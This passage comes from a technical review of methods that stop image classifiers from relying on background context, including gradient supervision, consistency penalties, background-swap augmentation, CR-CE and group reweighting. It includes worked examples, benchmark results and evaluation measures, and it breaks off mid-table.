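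This makes object pairs useful against contexts that nobody has thought of. An editor who swaps lakes for forests does nothing about a bias towards overcast skies, whereas removing the gull under an overcast sky leaves the sky in place and so discourages a response to it. A network also can't satisfy gradient supervision by giving every image the same output. Its gradient would be zero, and the cosine would have no value. (Code that guards against division by zero usually sets the cosine to 0 in this case, which gives a loss of 1.)

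The corrective gradient of Surner and colleagues belongs with the consistency penalties, despite its name's similarity to gradient supervision. For label-preserving pairs, they multiply each feature by its last-layer weights to get its contribution to each class, and correct the network when these contributions differ within a pair.

The idea of training a network to have a flat response in chosen directions goes back to the early 1990s. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, wanted networks that recognise handwritten digits despite small shifts and rotations. They rotated an image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original and divided by the angle. The result, the tangent vector t, gives the direction in which the image starts to move as it rotates. To the usual error they added, for each image and each kind of distortion,

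‖K − J · t‖²

where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input, so that J · t is the slope of the outputs along t, and K is the slope that the user wants. Setting K to zero asks for invariance. The formula also allows other values, so one could ask for a particular rise along an object change. That would fix the strength of the response, which the cosine leaves open, while leaving the response in all other directions free.

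If the slope is zero for horizontal and vertical shifts, it is also zero for small diagonal ones, so a few tangent vectors cover many distortions. Simard and colleagues also found that training with Tangent Prop was faster than adding distorted copies to the data. In a small test, a network with a single input learned a function with three flat stretches in about 1,300 passes through the data with Tangent Prop and 8,000 with extra examples. Each pass was also shorter, so the overall speed-up was about tenfold. They explain that ordinary training on slightly distorted copies is inefficient because each copy is nearly the same as its original and adds little new information.

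*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) lists the computation Tangent Prop requires as its main practical drawback, and adds that distortions beyond the basic geometric ones may need their own code. Background swaps are also difficult because, while a rotation can be arbitrarily small, there is no natural series of small changes that turns a lake into a forest. An image halfway between the two is a double exposure. The consistency penalty avoids this problem by comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and edited images. For a very small edit, the difference between outputs is approximately g · (x′ − x), so its square is the Tangent Prop penalty with K = 0, apart from a factor for the size of the edit.

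### When edits change only some of the valid cues

The main objection to label-changing edits comes from work on text. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a picture caption about two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence "the two children are eating something" false. If every edit changes the verb, the number stays the same in both sentences of each pair while the label flips. A model can then fit these pairs without using the number, although the number also affects the label.

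Joshi and He analyze this for a linear model with squared error. The label is 1 or −1, and every feature equals a multiple of the label plus random noise. Some features are valid cues and others are spurious. If the edits move all the valid cues to the opposite class, training on the originals and edits together correctly gives the spurious features zero weight. If the edits move only some of the valid cues, the rest also get zero weight, because they keep their values when the label changes, just as spurious features do.

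Whether the loss outweighs the benefit depends on m, the share of the valid signal that the edited cues carry, measured by squared distances between the class averages. Joshi and He set the total strength of the valid cues equal to that of the spurious ones, and test on data where the spurious features no longer correlate with the label. They define error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the ideal model, which uses every valid cue and nothing else. Plain training gives an error of 1/6, and they conclude that training on partial edits gives a higher error whenever m is below 0.767.

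The published proof leaves out one term. The edited and unedited cues both follow the label, so they are also correlated with each other. If one includes this correlation, the error after partial edits is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

which is larger than 1/6 only when m is below 0.5. The objection survives in a milder form. In this model, edits that change less than half of the valid signal are worse than no edits at all.

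Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, reach the same conclusion with a different linear classifier and call the effect myopia. They measure the cosine between each classifier's weights and those of the ideal classifier. If plain training would give the edited, unedited and spurious features equally large weights, their formulas give a cosine of 0.82 for plain training and 0.71 for training on partial edits, so the plain classifier is closer to the ideal. If the spurious features are much stronger than the rest, the classifier trained on partial edits is closer.

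Adding a second object cue to the worked example shows how the problem affects gradient supervision. The classifier now sees the bill and the feet, each equal to the label plus its own noise with variance 1, and the background, which again matches the label in 90% of images. The editor changes only the bill, and the label changes to match. The difference is then d = (2, 0, 0), and the gradient loss is zero only if the feet get no weight. The table gives the best weights for training with the gradient loss added to the classification loss on the original images. The last column shows accuracy on new images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label.

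| λ | Bill | Feet | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.197 | 0.374 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 85% |
| Limit of large λ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Training with even a very large λ beats plain training here, because the background is such a strong false cue, but it scores well below the 92% that equal weights on bill and feet would give. A consistency penalty on background edits reaches 92%, since it penalizes only the background weight. On images like those in the training set, the classifier that uses only the bill scores 84%, compared with 94% for plain training.

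Joshi and He found the same pattern in a real pretrained language model, RoBERTa. They trained it on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions of them, all made with one type of edit. Compared with training on the same number of unedited examples, training with edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on test examples with inserted words from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on examples with a replaced word, and from 69.3% to 55.0% on examples with a changed negation.

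### Ways to limit the damage

If some edits change the bill and others change the feet, the differences are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). A linear model's weight vector can't be parallel to both, but the average loss is lowest when the bill and feet have equal weights and the background has zero weight. The loss is then 0.29, so a gradient loss that levels off above zero doesn't necessarily mean training has failed. Joshi and He kept the number of text examples fixed and increased the number of edit types, which raised accuracy on a different dataset. Adding more edits of the same type helped less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, training on edited data gave lower accuracy on that dataset than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

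When an infilling network removes an entire gull from an image, the bill and the feet disappear together. The COCO edits remove whole objects in this way, so the objection applies to them much less than to one-word edits of a sentence. It still applies to valid cues outside the removed area, such as a bird's reflection in the water.

Complete edits have a problem too, because the loss pushes the classifier to weight each cue in proportion to its change in d, regardless of how reliable the cue is. Suppose the feet are hard to see, and their noise has variance 4 instead of 1. An edit of the whole bird still changes both cues by 2, so a very large λ forces their weights to be equal. Accuracy is then 81%, compared with 87% for the best weights and 84% for using the bill alone.

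In the table, λ = 1 gives better accuracy than any larger value. At λ = 0.1, the background weight falls by a fifth but the weight on the feet falls by only 6%, partly because the classifier relies on the feet for some of the information it used to get from the background. Choosing λ requires validation images whose context differs from the training data, because plain training looks best on images like the training ones.

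If every original image also has a partially edited partner in the ordinary training data, the classification loss alone gives the feet zero weight, so a small λ has little effect. The remedy is to use fewer partially edited images. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, the model trained on insertions matched or beat the one trained without edits on all six types of test example.

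### Follow-ups and replications

Few researchers have followed up gradient supervision, and no replication on images seems to have appeared by 2026. Recent work uses counterfactual examples in other ways. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a program generates edited images, and a teacher accepts or rejects each one before it joins the training data. The teacher can be a person, a second network or a simple rule. The rule compares the pair difference with a mask of the valid features and rejects edits that mostly changed other parts of the image. It uses the pair difference to check the edits rather than to supervise the gradient.

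*Counterfactual Training* (2026) has the model generate its own counterfactuals while it learns. In each round, an optimiser changes some training examples until the model assigns them to a randomly chosen class. Training then uses the changed examples alongside real examples of that class. The method mainly aims to make the model's explanations plausible, not to remove a known spurious context.

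The closest thing to a replication is on text. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient supervision on four pretrained language models and two tasks, using hand-edited sentences. Gradient supervision had higher average accuracy on datasets that differ from the training data than ordinary training on the same edited sentences in five of the eight comparisons. Its largest gain was 1.5 points and its largest loss was 1.9 points.

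Qiu and colleagues' own method adds a contrastive loss that pushes each sentence away from its edited partner and from other sentences with different labels. Because those other sentences differ in many ways, the loss encourages the model to keep cues that the edits never touched. In all eight comparisons, this method had the highest average of the four that used edited sentences.

They also tested a much simpler method, putting each sentence and its edited partner in the same training batch and using only the ordinary classification loss. This beat random shuffling in seven of the eight comparisons. Gradient supervision, which also keeps partners in the same batch, beat this simple pairing in only three. Teney and colleagues did not run this control on COCO, so part of their gain there may come from keeping the pairs together rather than from the gradient loss.

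## Choosing between a consistency penalty, plain augmentation and other corrections

Developers can add edited images to the training set under their correct labels, without a special loss function. This is data augmentation, the closest alternative to a consistency penalty. Other methods act on the classifier's gradient, the evidence it uses from each part of the image, or the weight given to each group, and some of them need no edited images.

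### Plain augmentation can reach the same end point

In the two-cue example, the model scores a photograph as w_c·c + w_b·b, where c is the evidence from the bird and b is the background. Suppose a program now puts every bird on a random background, water or land with equal probability. The products b·y and b·c then average 0 instead of 0.8, and the average squared error becomes

2w_c² + w_b² − 2w_c + 1

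The minimum is at w_c = 0.5 and w_b = 0, which the consistency penalty also approaches as λ grows. With unlimited data, the penalty therefore adds nothing to random background swaps, which have no λ to tune.

This holds if the composites replace the original photographs. If the developer keeps the originals and adds one random-background copy of each, b·y still averages 0.4 and w_b is 0.217. With seven such copies of each original, w_b falls to 0.050. Adding one copy on the opposite background instead brings w_b to zero, because every bird then appears once in each habitat.

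*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for multilayer networks without nonlinear steps. Under squared error, augmentation leads to the same optimum as building the invariance into the network, and a penalty with a suitable λ performs very similarly. In the paper's experiment, augmentation needed four times as many samples as the built-in version, while the penalty needed no extra samples. With background edits, the penalty loses this advantage over augmentation, because the network has to process both images of a pair to compute it.

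### What a penalty adds when data is limited

In a small dataset, random backgrounds match the labels slightly too often or too rarely by chance. With n composites in the two-cue example, the resulting background weight is typically about √(0.5/n) in magnitude, which is 0.1 for 50 images and 0.01 for 5,000. A very large consistency penalty removes this weight even with a single clean pair, at least in a linear model.

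Yang, Dong and colleagues work out the general linear case in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. They assume N training examples with d features each, and labels that equal a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². Every example has some edited copies with the same correct label. The number d_aug counts the independent directions in which the edits change the features. One method fits the original examples under the constraint that every copy gets the same output as its original, which amounts to an infinite λ. The other fits the originals and copies together as ordinary data. Their expected errors, beyond that of the true function, are

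consistency: (d − d_aug)·σ²/N

augmentation: (d − d_aug + d′)·σ²/N

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the edits. The constraint removes d_aug directions before the fit begins. Augmentation leaves them in, so the regression has to learn from noisy labels that they are useless.

For example, with 30 features, 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and edits that change 25 of the features, the consistency error is 5/50 = 0.1. If the edits double those features, and the features are uncorrelated in the sample, d′ is 22.5 and the augmentation error is 0.55. If the edits reverse the sign of those features, d′ is zero and the augmentation error is also 0.1. A copy on the opposite background reverses the sign of b, so in the two-cue example plain augmentation with such copies does as well as the consistency penalty, even with few images.

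The theorem assumes that the true function is linear, that the edits do not change the correct label, and that the originals and copies together determine a unique regression solution. Its error measure covers only the original and edited inputs used in training. It therefore shows that a penalty uses noisy data more efficiently, but not that it protects against a change of habitat.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 100 training images per class and generic edits such as crops and colour changes.

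| Edited copies per image | Augmentation | Penalty, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 70.8% |
| 7 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 69.3% | 70.3% |

The penalty's lead over plain augmentation shrinks from 2.1 points with one copy to 1.0 with fifteen, as expected if the penalty helps by making better use of few copies. The lead also depends on tuning λ. In another set of runs with seven copies, augmentation scored 69.4%, and the penalty scored higher at λ = 5 and 10 but lower at λ = 1 and 20.

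The penalty may have a second advantage when edits are flawed. In the version that Yang and colleagues study, the classifier never trains on the label of an edited image. If an edit slightly changes the correct answer, augmentation trains the classifier on a wrong label, and more data of the same kind does not remove the error. In their linear analysis, a penalty with a well-chosen finite λ avoids this, and its error goes to zero as the data grows. The results on photographs were less clear. When ten random transformations in a row distorted each copy, the penalty scored 69.0% and augmentation 69.7%. The penalty weight stayed at 10 in that test, which may have been too high for such heavy edits. Many methods also add the classification loss on the edited image to the penalty, and so lose this advantage.

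A penalty is most clearly useful when adding the copies does not balance the data. For example, the recompressed portraits that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used helped only when a penalty paired them with the originals. A developer can also compute a penalty on unlabelled photographs.

### Replacing backgrounds and removing objects

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, add two edited copies of each photograph to the training images, with no penalty on differences within a pair. One copy has a new background and keeps its label, and the other has the object removed. A program makes the copies, but it needs an outline or bounding box of the object in every photograph it edits.

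The copy without the object has no correct class, since "empty lake" is not one of the classes. Chang and colleagues therefore tried three losses based on which class is missing from the picture. In the table, y is the class of the removed object, p is the network's list of class probabilities and p_y is the probability of y.

| Loss on the image without its object | Lowest when | Result |
|---|---|---|
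| −log(1 − p_y) | The removed class has probability 0 | Best of the three |
| KL(equal probabilities for all classes ‖ p) | All classes are equally likely | Did little to remove the reliance on background |
| KL(equal probabilities for all classes except y ‖ p) | The removed class has probability 0 and the others are equal | Worse than −log(1 − p_y) |

They adopted −log(1 − p_y). The full objective adds this term to the cross-entropy on the original photograph and on the copy with the new background, all with equal weight, so again there is no λ to tune.

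With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the loss trains the classifier to call an empty lake a landbird. The two-cue example, where removing the bird sets c to 0, shows the likely effect. If the model trains on the originals and these empty scenes together, and each empty scene has the opposite label, w_b is −0.24. This corrects too much, because water now counts against "waterbird". If each empty scene instead has a target of 0, which means equal probabilities for the two classes, w_b is +0.24, and the correction is too small. A deep network can tell an empty scene from one with a bird, so it need not overcorrect.

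On Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues measured accuracy separately for birds in their usual habitat and in the other one.

| Training | Usual habitat | Other habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Backgrounds replaced with random noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Birds removed and the holes filled by a generator | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both edits | 94.8% | 89.6% |

The networks still classified birds in their usual habitat more accurately than birds outside it, so they did not overshoot. Removal lowered accuracy in the usual habitat by about 3 points, while noise backgrounds did not lower it. The modest gain from noise also fits the two-cue example. A noise background is neither water nor land, so it has b = 0. Adding one such copy of each original lowers w_b only from 0.588 to 0.476, whereas a copy on a random real background would lower it to 0.217.

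How the hole is filled matters much more when the bird is removed than it did in AutoBackSwap's composites, where crude fillings lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. When Chang and colleagues filled the holes with shuffled pixels, accuracy in the other habitat was 71.7%, lower than with plain training. The patch itself probably revealed the missing bird. On ImageNet-9 they cut out a rectangle instead of the exact outline, because a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog.

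On ImageNet-9, training with backgrounds of shuffled pixels gave higher accuracy than training with removed objects, but reduced reliance on the background less. Shuffled backgrounds raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.5% on the original images, and from 47.5% to 53.3% on images with a background from another class. Removing objects lowered accuracy on the original images to 80.5% and raised it to only 50.0% on the images with swapped backgrounds. Swapping in another class's background raised the predicted probability of that class by 10.1 points after plain training, 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 after training with removed objects. Part of the accuracy gain from new backgrounds therefore probably comes from extra training in recognising the object.

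Performance on real photographs was harder to improve. The Caltech Camera Traps dataset contains photographs of 15 classes of animals at 20 places in the American Southwest, and the hard test uses places that are absent from training. The score was AUC, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of the images and 50 for a random one. Plain training scored 70.2, and training with either kind of edit alone scored between 68.9 and 71.9, depending on how the holes were filled. Scores varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The network that filled the holes had not been trained on camera-trap images, which may have limited the results.

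### Penalising the gradient on the background

If someone has already outlined the objects, a loss term can act on the background without any edited images. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced this approach in 2017 under the name "Right for the Right Reasons". They penalised the input gradient outside the marked region, using the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. Chang and colleagues found that this form did poorly. For their comparison they used the form from a later method, GradMask, which looks only at the logit f_y of the correct class:

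λ · average over background pixels j of (∂f_y/∂x_j)²

In the two-cue example, the gradient with respect to the background is w_b, so this penalty is λw_b², a quarter of the consistency penalty, and leads to the same end point. A deep network can more easily keep the penalty low while still using the background, because the gradient describes only tiny changes to a pixel. The network's score can be flat around every photograph of a lake and every photograph of a forest, and still differ between the two. A background swap measures that difference directly.

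This may be why the gradient penalty achieved so little on Waterbirds, where it raised accuracy in the other habitat from 76.1% to 77.6%. Adding it to both edits raised accuracy from 89.6% to 90.6%. But on the camera traps, it did better than either edit alone, with an AUC of 72.2 at new places. Combining it with the edit that removes animals raised the AUC to 74.0, the highest in the study. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits and the gradient penalty improve a classifier in different ways.

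Of the methods compared, the gradient penalty with λ = 1,000 produced the heatmaps of the network's evidence that best matched the outlines of the birds. But its accuracy in the other habitat was 72.4%, almost 4 percentage points below plain training. A heatmap that closely matches the bird is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the habitat.

### Suppressing the background's contribution to the score

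Setpal and Liu change the cross-entropy loss itself, using the patch contributions that add up to each logit in their networks. For a patch p and a class k, let v_k(p) be the patch's contribution to the correct class minus its contribution to class k. A positive value means that the patch favours the correct class over class k. Ordinary cross-entropy can then be written as

log Σ_k exp( −Σ_{all patches} v_k(p) )

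Their version, Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy (CR-CE), treats object and context patches differently:

log Σ_k exp( −Σ_{object patches} v_k(p) + Σ_{context patches} |v_k(p)| )

An object patch lowers the loss when it favours the correct class, as usual, but a context patch raises the loss whether it favours the correct class or counts against it. The formula takes the absolute value for each patch separately, so evidence for the correct class in one context patch cannot cancel evidence against it in another.

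Suppose there are two classes, and the bird adds 1 to the correct class's logit margin while the lake, as a single patch, adds 2. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.05, so training has almost nothing to correct. The CR-CE loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31. Reducing the lake's contribution to zero would raise the ordinary loss to 0.31 and lower the CR-CE loss to the same value.

The formula uses differences between classes because adding the same amount to every class's contribution in a patch changes each class's heatmap but not the probabilities. A network can therefore satisfy a penalty on the raw heatmaps without changing what it predicts. Setpal and Liu show an example in a network trained with an older heatmap method. Its ordinary heatmap highlighted the object, but the differences between classes showed that context was driving the prediction.

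CR-CE needs a mask for every training image, but it doesn't need edited images, masks after training, or λ. Training on ImageNet took at most 6.1 hours, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary loss. Setpal and Liu also tested copy-paste augmentation, which adds one copy of each image with a background from another class. The table gives accuracy with a grid of 7 by 7 patches, and its Spawrious column shows the hard many-to-many test.

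| Training | Waterbirds-100, usual habitat | Waterbirds-100, other habitat | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.7% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| CR-CE | 94.4% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 87.5% |
| Copy-paste | 96.0% | 90.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% |
| Copy-paste and CR-CE | 95.4% | 92.6% | 73.8% | 77.0% |

Copy-paste performs best by a wide margin on Waterbirds-100 but does worse than plain training on the other two datasets. CR-CE improves on plain training on all three datasets, although the gain on ImageNet-BG is only 1 point. It also beat the earlier heatmap methods in the comparison, but Setpal and Liu left the penalty weight for three of those methods at its default of 1, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

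The context share of the prediction on Waterbirds-100 fell from 46% to 13% with CR-CE, but accuracy in the other habitat stayed 21 points below accuracy in the usual one. One likely reason is that each patch in the last stage of a ResNet-50 draws on a much wider area of the image than its position in the grid suggests. A "bird" patch can therefore carry information about the lake that the loss cannot detect.

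Rough masks are good enough for this method only on some datasets, although Setpal and Liu describe it as tolerant of imperfect masks. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the masks until the overlap with the originals was only about 50%. On Waterbirds-100, accuracy in the other habitat fell slightly, from 73.3% to 72.6%. Accuracy fell from 87.5% to 82.2% on the hard Spawrious test and from 75.8% to 74.9% on ImageNet-BG, which leaves a gain of less than 1 point over plain training on both. The method also does not extend naturally to vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, because they mix information from all patches at every stage.

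### Reweighting fails without exceptions

Group reweighting gives more weight to the few training images that break the link between label and context, and it needs neither masks nor edited images. In the two-cue example, these are 10% of the images. If each of them counts nine times, b·y and b·c average 0, and the model again ends at w_c = 0.5 and w_b = 0.

On Waterbirds, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land needs about 62 times the weight of an image of a landbird on land for the two groups to count equally. Any mislabeled images among the 56 get that larger weight too.

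If there are no exceptions, b equals y in every image, so a model with w_b = 1 and w_c = 0 makes no error on any of them. Reweighting the images cannot change this, because zero error times any weight is still zero. A consistency penalty does not depend on exceptions, because the edited pairs supply the missing combinations. On the same data, it gives w_b = 1/(1 + 8λ), which is 0.11 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 10.

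Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds by training each method twice, once on the full training set and once without its 240 exceptions. They included several methods that act on groups or contexts:

- **DFR** (deep feature reweighting) trains a network plainly and then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group.
- **AFR** (automatic feature reweighting) also retrains the last layer, but it gives more weight to images that the plain network got wrong, so it needs no group labels.
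- **Group DRO**, the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss.
- **CORAL** penalises differences between contexts in how the network's features vary together.

They also ran Chang and colleagues' method with exact bird outlines, and AutoBackSwap with its rougher, learned masks. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

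| Method | ResNet-50, full data | ResNet-50, no exceptions | ViT, full data | ViT, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% | 59.9% | 19.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% | 64.1% | 20.8% |
| New backgrounds, removed objects | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
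| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

When the data contains exceptions, DFR comes within about 2 points of AutoBackSwap on the ResNet-50 without using any edited images. Without exceptions, DFR falls to 15.1%, less than half the figure for plain training. Only the two methods that use edited images stay well above the rest.

The method of Chang and colleagues lost 7 points on the ResNet-50 and 33 on the ViT, even though it had better outlines than AutoBackSwap. One difference is that it keeps the original photographs in training, while AutoBackSwap trains only on composites. When the training set has no exceptions, every original fits the false rule. In the two-cue example, training on the originals plus one random-background copy of each gives a background weight of 0.217 with exceptions and 0.286 without, while training on composites alone gives zero in both cases.

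Roder and Schweighofer's tuning gives some reason for caution. They tuned all methods on the full Waterbirds data and reused the settings for the version without exceptions, which may partly explain why the reweighting methods did worse than plain training. For the ViT, they converted the settings by a general rule instead of tuning again. They also chose settings partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so even the "no exceptions" figures depend on having exceptions for validation.

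Unlike background swaps, generic augmentation did not improve worst-group accuracy. Blending pairs of images, pasting rectangles from one image into another and changing colours left it at 74.3% on the full data and lowered it to 15.9% on the data without exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these edits strengthen the bias towards the background.

### Spawrious and a conflict between two studies

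The same contrast appears within a single dataset, Spawrious. Its one-to-one setting includes a shared background that supplies exceptions, but its many-to-many setting has none. The table gives worst-group accuracy from Roder and Schweighofer's comparison.

| Test | Plain | Group DRO | New backgrounds, removed objects | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
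| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

Group DRO beats plain training in all three one-to-one tests but loses to it in all three many-to-many tests. The two methods that use edited images score similarly in most rows. On the hard many-to-many test, AutoBackSwap's results varied by more than 6 points between runs, so the difference there is weak evidence that either method is better. On Spurious Vehicles, which has only the many-to-many setting, plain training and every reweighting method scored below 10%, while both methods that use edited images reached about 87%.

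These results conflict with Setpal and Liu's copy-paste results. On the hard many-to-many test, pasting dogs onto new backgrounds lowered overall accuracy from 81.5% to 43.0% in Setpal and Liu's experiments, while AutoBackSwap raised it from 74.9% to 85.7% in the other study. Setpal and Liu conclude that pasting gives too weak a signal in larger and more realistic tasks, but AutoBackSwap's results on the same dataset are evidence against this.

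How Setpal and Liu made and used the copies may matter more. They kept the originals and drew each new background only from other classes. In an untouched image the background then points to the right class, and in a pasted image it rules out the class it came from. A network that can spot pasted edges can use both rules, and it will apply the first to the test images, which have none. All Waterbirds-100 images, including the originals, have pasted edges, so this shortcut is harder to learn there. AutoBackSwap avoids the problem by training only on composites and drawing their backgrounds from every class. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would take only two more training runs, one without the originals and one with backgrounds from all classes.

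### Which method to try first

None of the methods in the 2026 comparison uses a pure consistency penalty. CORAL is the closest, but it compares whole contexts rather than the two images in a pair. Other studies, such as that of Surner and colleagues, used different baselines and tuning. It is therefore unknown whether a penalty would improve on AutoBackSwap's 92.2%. A fair test would paste each bird onto two backgrounds, train on both images with the ordinary loss, and vary only the penalty weight λ, starting from zero.

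Until someone runs that test, composites that replace the originals are the best starting point for a developer whose training data has no exceptions, because they have the strongest results and no λ to tune. A penalty is worth adding when edited images are scarce or unbalanced between the classes. If the data already contains a few hundred exceptions with known contexts, retraining the last layer is much less work than making edited images, and it performed almost as well on Waterbirds.

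| Method | Supervision needed | Extra cost | Works without exceptions? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composites as ordinary data | Object masks, or a few hundred rough ones to train a detector | Making the composites | Yes | Pasted edges become a cue, especially if the originals stay in training |
| Consistency penalty | Label-preserving pairs | A second image per example, and tuning λ | Yes, but no direct comparison with composites | Flawed pairs teach the network to ignore parts of the object |
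| New backgrounds and removed objects | A mask or box for each edited image | Two more images per example, and a good infilling network | Mostly, though much less well with a ViT | The filled hole gives away the missing object |
| Gradient penalty on the background | A mask or box for each image | Second-order derivatives, and tuning λ | Little evidence | Heatmaps improve while accuracy does not |
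| CR-CE | A mask for each image, and a convolutional network | About a tenth more training time | Partly | Poor masks can remove most of the gain |
| DFR or Group DRO | Context labels, and exceptions in the data | Small | No | A handful of images decides the result |

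## Testing whether the classifier has become invariant

A falling consistency penalty shows only that the classifier is treating paired training images more alike. It may still rely on the background in other images, and its predictions may be wrong. Four measures are commonly used, and a classifier can score well on any one of them but poorly on another.

| Measure | Question it answers | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
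|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Does the predicted class change when only the context changes? | Label-preserving pairs kept out of training | Whether either prediction is right |
| Worst-group accuracy | Does the classifier fail on some combination of label and context? | Class and context labels for the test images | Contexts that nobody labelled |
| Accuracy on swapped backgrounds | Does the classifier still recognise objects in new scenery? | Test images with replaced backgrounds | Whether the scenery or the editing caused an error |
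| Context share of the score | Where in the image does the evidence come from? | Object masks and a network whose score splits by patch | Whether that evidence changes the answer |

### Zero disagreement is not accuracy

Surner and colleagues calculate the disagreement rate on each batch of training pairs and hold back the ordinary classification update when the rate is too high. A test of invariance needs pairs that the classifier was not trained on.

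Suppose a test shows each of 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds once on water and once on land. The first classifier below labels large birds as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, and 40 of the waterbirds and 20 of the landbirds are large. The second labels 45 birds of each class correctly on either background, but labels the other five in each class according to the background. The third labels every image "landbird".

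| Classifier | Disagreement rate | Accuracy, usual habitat | Accuracy, other habitat | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by size | 0% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Follows the scenery for 10 birds | 10% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Always "landbird" | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The first and third classifiers ignore the background completely, yet the second is the only one worth using.

Equal accuracy in both habitats doesn't prove that a classifier is invariant. If it gets five birds right only in their usual habitat and five others right only in the other habitat, the two accuracies are equal, but its prediction changed for ten birds, which only the disagreement rate measures.

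The disagreement rate counts only changes in the predicted class. A fall in the probability of "waterbird" from 0.99 to 0.51 therefore counts as agreement, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as disagreement. It helps to report the average change in probability as well.

### Reading the context share

The context share helps show which parts of an image a classifier uses. Setpal and Liu found that, in one photograph of a baseball player, the playing field supplied 61.4% of a plainly trained network's prediction. But the share is a poor substitute for testing on changed images. A heatmap penalty that Rao and colleagues studied in 2023 raised the context share on Waterbirds-100 from 46% to 56%, which by itself would suggest that the penalty had made things worse, yet accuracy in the other habitat rose from 41.7% to 51.3%.

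This may be partly because the share adds up absolute values. If the bird contributes 1 to the score and two patches of lake contribute 2 and −2, the context share is 80%, even though the lake has no net effect on the prediction.

### The Backgrounds Challenge

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues published the best-known set of background tests in *Noise or Signal* (2020). It uses the nine broad classes of ImageNet-9. They separated each object from its background and recombined the parts in seven ways:

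| Variant | Where the object was | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | A black rectangle | Original |
| Only-BG-T | A rectangle tiled with nearby background | Original |
| No-FG | A black silhouette | Original |
| Only-FG | The object | Black |
| Mixed-Same | The object | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | The object | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | The object | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

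The first three variants show how far a classifier gets without the object. The summary figure, the BG-Gap, comes from two of the mixed variants:

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them, the BG-Gap, largely excludes the damage done by cutting and pasting. Suppose a classifier scores 96% on the original images, 88% on Mixed-Same and 78% on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy falls 18 points from the original images to Mixed-Rand, but 8 of those points are lost even when the new background suits the class, so the BG-Gap is 10 points. An invariant classifier has a BG-Gap near zero, but so does one that guesses at random, so the gap means little without the two accuracies.

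The challenge is harsher than a test with random backgrounds because an adversary can pick the background most likely to fool the classifier for each object. Xiao and colleagues reported that classifiers could then misclassify up to 87.5% of the images whose objects they had otherwise recognised. Testing with random backgrounds gives an average over scenes, which can hide a few that reliably fool the classifier.

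CLAD+ had already reached 89.3% accuracy on random backgrounds by 2022, only about 6 points below its accuracy on the original images. Because that gap is small, the test is of limited use for comparing newer methods that also start from a pretrained network.

### Newer tests

Piekarek and Szyc presented ImageNet-BG in October 2025. It keeps the full range of ImageNet classes, with backgrounds replaced by hand. Setpal and Liu used it to test three networks trained in the standard way.

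| Network | Ordinary images | Replaced backgrounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
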